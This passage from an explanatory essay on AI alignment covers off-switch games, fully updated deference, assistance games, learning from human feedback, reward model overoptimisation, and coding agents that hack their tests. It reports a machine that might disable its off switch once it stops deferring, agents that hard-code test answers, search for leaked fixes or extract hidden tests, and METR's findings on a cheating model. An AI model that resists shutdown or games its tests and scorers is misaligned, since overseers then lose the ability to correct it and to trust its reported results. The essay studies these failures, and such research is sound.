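A machine can also stop deferring even if it has no bug. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, call a broader version of this the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers because people have information it lacks, so once it has learned all it can from them, it has no reason to defer.

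If long observation raises the probability that the action is good from 0.6 to 0.999 in the earlier example, waiting for a perfect judge is only 0.012 better than acting. The machine should then ignore anybody who makes more than about one mistake in 830 decisions.

If the machine is right, this does little harm. But it may have become confident because it started with a wrong model of how people choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that such an error can't be detected from behaviour alone. The machine would then treat the person's attempt to stop it as one of her mistakes. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay about the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical machine that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. The machine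 has a reason to ask people about colours, but not to let them stop it from making paperclips.

In *Hard problem of corrigibility*, the objectors ask for a machine that allows for its whole formula for learning from people being wrong, without treating this as just another possibility to assign a probability to. Giving the machine more kinds of uncertainty would therefore not satisfy them. Nobody has yet defined this requirement precisely enough to program.

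Supporters of assistance games reply that a machine that has learned what people want should stop deferring, just as good parents don't do whatever an angry toddler demands. If it has learned the wrong thing, they say, the fault lies in its prior or its model of human choice, which designers have to get right whatever method they use. Some supporters add that the objectors' demand is impossible to meet, because no rational agent would let people keep changing its mind after concluding that those people were mistaken.

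The second reply identifies the real disagreement, which is that the objectors doubt anyone will get the prior right and want a form of control that works even if value learning fails. Uncertainty about the goal cannot provide such control, because it is part of the same learning process. Carey's fixed shutdown instruction doesn't depend on learning, but it fails if the machine can find a way round it.

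### When each side knows something

The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that even a correctly designed machine with a perfectly rational user should sometimes act without asking.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, which is either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

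| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This works because legacy code can do little damage, while modern code could crash the computer.

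The assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found cases where the assistant defers less, rather than more, when the user learns more or the assistant knows less. Letting the two communicate never lowers their best expected reward, but a limited channel can also make the assistant defer less. A full report avoids this problem, because if the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, she could make every decision herself, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

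These results assume a single round with no penalty for asking. In the earlier example, if the penalty were more than 4.8, even a perfect judge would not be worth consulting.

### Reading an action as a message

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of assistance games that a robot can solve exactly with little computation. In these games, a single action by the person can reveal her goal. The paper also gives an example of how a robot can become impossible to correct if it assumes that she acts as if she were alone.

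A person and a robot are taking turns building one of two shapes, and have stacked two blocks so far. For shape A, the person's only correct next move is to add a block at the side. For shape B, she could add one at the side or on top. The robot will place the last block.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for shape A, and the person, who wants A, adds a block at the side. Somebody building B alone would do the same half the time, so the robot's probability for A rises only to

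0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The machine still assigns B a higher probability, so it adds a block on top and completes B. If she had added the top block herself, the machine would have added one at the side, which also completes B. If the starting probability of A is below one third, she can't get shape A whatever she does.

The robot can solve this problem by assuming that she chooses her move with the robot in mind. If she wanted B, she would do better to put the block on top, because nobody builds A that way. So if she puts it at the side, the robot can infer that she wants A. Like the person making paperclips and staples, she communicates her goal through a choice that otherwise hardly matters.

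This helps only if she takes the robot into account. If people build as if they were alone, and one in four wants A, then 60 per cent of those who add a block at the side want B, and the robot will build them the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the change is still an improvement, even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate, because it gives her more control over the outcome.

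### Building houses in Minecraft

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on the building game Minecraft. Only the person sees a plan of the house, but both the person and the assistant can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. They share a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one.

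An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost reward. One attempted fix was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level but must be given the rules for winning. AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions and choose the best.

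The method also needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of how they played. Models that simply maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The best combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. With this simulated person, the assistants performed as follows:

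| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the simulated person took |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts what a builder would do next | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Real people then built the same house with different assistants and rated each assistant's helpfulness out of 5. AssistanceZero scored 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would break similar ones.

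This is good evidence that a huge number of possible goals does not by itself make assistance games unworkable. But every goal was a house from the same collection, and the designers could state exactly what counted as success, so the assistant was uncertain only about which house the person wanted. The study also measured how much the assistant helped with building, but not whether people could stop it.

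Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. A message would count as an action, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that isn't sure what the user wants would have a reason to ask. It would not be rewarded for fooling the user unless it also fooled the judge.

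## Reward models learned from human judgements

Today's language models learn their goals by a simpler method than an assistance game. People judge examples of a program's behaviour, a second program learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the first program to score well on the predictions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, but this method uses judgements instead, which helps when a person can't do the task herself. For example, a person can see whether a one-legged robot landed a backflip upright even if she couldn't easily steer it through one.

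### Training with two keys

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) described TAMER, a method in which a trainer watches an agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback for taking action a in state s. After each key press, it compares the feedback with its prediction and corrects the function by a fraction of the error. It leaves the function unchanged when the trainer presses nothing, because she may have stopped paying attention.

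The agent then takes whichever action has the highest Ĥ(s, a). Unlike a reinforcement learner, it doesn't add up future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already thought about the long-term effects before she presses a key. If a Tetris piece leaves a hole that will cause trouble ten moves later, she disapproves at once, and the agent doesn't have to work out which of the ten moves caused it.

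In faster tasks, the agent has already taken further actions by the time the trainer reacts. In mountain car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so the program divided the credit for each key press among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Human feedback quickly produced decent Tetris agents. In a 2009 comparison, agents trained by nine people cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game, while the best rival method cleared 5. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had already reported an average of more than 50. Some other methods eventually did far better, including a genetic algorithm that reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further, so their own understanding of good play limited its performance.

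### Comparing two clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked a person only to watch two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and say which was better. The agent then used reinforcement learning to learn which actions led to good clips.

The reward model gives a score to every moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the total. The method assumes that

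P(she prefers clip 1) = e^(score 1) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2))

If the scores are 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The formula applies the assumption in Ramachandran and Amir's model of an error-prone demonstrator to a choice between clips. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so comparisons, like demonstrations, can't reveal a constant added to every score. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and limits the model's confidence in any choice to 95 per cent.

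To fit the reward model, the program adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log P(the clip she chose)

Ignoring the allowance for random answers, the loss in the example increases by 0.31 if she chooses clip 1 and by 1.31 if she chooses clip 2. An unexpected answer therefore changes the model more than an expected one. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs that she can't compare.

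Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning improves its policy using the reward model's scores.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to the person.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

The program chooses the pairs by training several reward models and looking for clips on which they disagree. This is a rough way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

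| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning on most games, but the agent never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |

People took three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25.

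In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human judgements beat a standard learner that received the game's own score. The standard learner rarely passed another car by chance, so it had little to learn from. People preferred any clip in which the agent came closer to passing a car, and these preferences acted as a shaping bonus that nobody had to write by hand.

The comparisons have to continue as the agent improves. In one experiment, a simulated judge made all its comparisons at the beginning of training, so the reward model was trained only on unskilled play. The resulting Pong agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

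Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can only state preferences. However, it leaves out an important part of that game, the agent's own uncertainty about the reward, which would give it a reason to ask a question or defer to an off switch. Their agent instead averages the predictions of its reward models and pursues the average as if it were the true reward.

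### The 2018 agenda and what became of it

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed building on this method until it could make agents follow their users' intentions in any domain. Their plan relied on the assumptions that a program can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They set aside whose preferences an agent should follow, and warned that the plan might not succeed.

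Recursive reward modelling is a proposal for training agents on tasks whose results are too complicated for a person to judge alone. Agents trained on easier tasks help the person judge the next agent. Suppose a user can't tell whether a large program is secure. She could first train an agent to find security flaws, since she can check each flaw it reports, and then use its reports to judge a second agent that writes programs.

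The first half of the agenda became normal practice for language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Judges compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns from their choices, and developers train the language model on the reward model's scores. By the time Gao, Schulman and Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers had used the method for summarising, answering questions and general assistance. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, and trained ChatGPT in much the same way. The recursive half progressed more slowly, and Gao and colleagues still described human feedback as a first step towards it.

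### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained on its scores will drift towards replies that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues measured how much harm this does. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models while tracking its score from the gold model.

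They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The alternative was reinforcement learning. To measure how far each method had moved the replies from those of the original language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, d. The gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

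best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α sets how quickly the replies improve at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. For illustration, take α = 0.8 and β = 0.2:

| Replies to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
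| 150 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The smaller model's score keeps rising even as the replies get worse, so a developer who sees only that score won't notice the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score that optimisation could reach, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, although the researchers suspected that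 this result depended on their settings.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that the reward model scores 2 points above average then has a gold score 1 point above average, on average. The gold score rises half as fast as the reward model's score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were better in every training comparison, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, and the language model will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

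Fresh judgements should reduce this problem, as they did in Pong. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the reward model k times during reinforcement learning would add βd log k to the final gold score. They assumed that α and β stay the same each time, but did not test this.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements of which reply was better, and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted the results of these methods.

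More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The formula also implies that K should grow with the logarithm of M. If K grows faster than that, the language model risks over-optimising, and if it grows more slowly, the developer gives up some of the possible improvement.

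Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth over that range, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. In their main experiment, √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score and log M accounted for 99.0 per cent, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two. It clearly rules out growth in proportion to M, which accounted for 57.1 per cent.

All these experiments used an AI model as the standard of quality, so they leave out the errors people make. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained with human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it. Even a reward model that predicted the judges' ratings perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour.

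### Replacing the judge with a test

For programming tasks, developers now rely mostly on automatic checks. In the usual arrangement, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), the agent receives a copy of a software project and a description of a fault, and earns its reward if the repaired project passes hidden tests. This needs no human judge, so developers can run it on a huge scale.

A test is someone's written specification of success, not an inference about what people want, and it can be wrong in the same way as the mail agent's empty-inbox reward. For example, if an agent has to write a function that sorts lists and the tests try only three lists, a function that stores the three sorted lists and returns the right one passes every test without sorting anything. Agents can also delete tests, or make a program quit early with a code that signals success.

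Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing the tests can differ from doing the job. They set 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000. The agent could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping the results one at a time, while a hidden test did both in one query. The measure was

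gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so they differed only on the hidden ones. The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in task size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

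Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking. That label is too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to make its features work together and fails will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The gap is good evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of the code, but it doesn't show how often agents cheat.

### Counting the cheating

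METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted instances of cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same tools. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

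| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. One reason is that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder, so a few judgements about whether the model cheated can change the result a lot. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

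Gui tested whether models look for a leaked answer when there isn't one. Developers often build programming tasks from the history of public projects, and a careless copy of a project can still contain the later change that fixed the bug. Gui removed those changes, cut off network access, and ran nine models three times on each of 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. The agents could read the code but not edit it.

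Nearly every model searched for the answer. The agents usually tried to solve the task themselves first and searched when they got stuck. They looked for later versions in the project's history, then for deleted material in the history's raw storage, and finally for copies elsewhere on the machine. They rarely searched on easier problems. Gui picked tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary work. The most serious category also includes some commands with innocent uses, such as listing the installed libraries. An engineer might well do that to fix a failure to link to a library, which was one of the 20 tasks.

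After investigating an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation, METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### How the early predictions have fared

Russell warned in 2015 that better decision-making can make the outcome worse when the objective is wrong. Gao and colleagues' measurements support this, because the same language model gives worse replies when it optimises the same reward model harder. The results on tests also support what the circling bicycle and EURISKO's fleets had suggested, that a capable enough search finds loopholes the designer missed.

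The effect of making the agents themselves more capable is less clear. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, but the model with the highest cheating rate METR measured was among the strongest of its time. These results are compatible because a stronger model is better both at making features work together, which shrinks the gap, and at finding bugs in a test environment.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark expected very capable agents to try to manipulate or seize their reward signals. Stealing a hidden test is closer to that behavior, but it doesn't change how the agent is scored. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tests the prediction more directly, using 38 tasks. In each task, the agent can read the scorer, and in some cases edit it, while a separate evaluator that the agent can't access recalculates the result from other data.

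None of these measurements shows whether trained agents aim at reward. Gui argues that searching for leaked answers is a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers did leak. A model that aimed for a high score for its own sake would run the same searches. Researchers would have to compare models trained with and without such leaks to distinguish these explanations. The measurements also don't test whether an agent that is uncertain about its goal would accept correction, because ordinary training on a reward model or a set of tests doesn't produce such uncertainty.

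Researchers disagree about how strongly a system can safely optimise an imperfect objective. Leike and colleagues assumed that programs could learn intentions accurately enough. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that some error will always remain, that strong optimisation can turn a small error into a large failure, and that nobody can predict how much optimisation that would take. They conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a limit on optimisation, and they expect people to lose control of the systems without one. Their prediction about losing control also assumes that capable agents will come to resist correction, which the experiments on reward models don't address.

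The best-of-n formula correctly predicted the decline at 60,000 replies, beyond the range of the original data. This does not settle the dispute, because the researchers could fit α and β only because they had the gold scores. A developer outside the laboratory has to estimate true quality from fresh human judgements or hidden tests, and the dispute is about whether those estimates will stay reliable as systems improve.

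METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and attempts to conceal it, OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.
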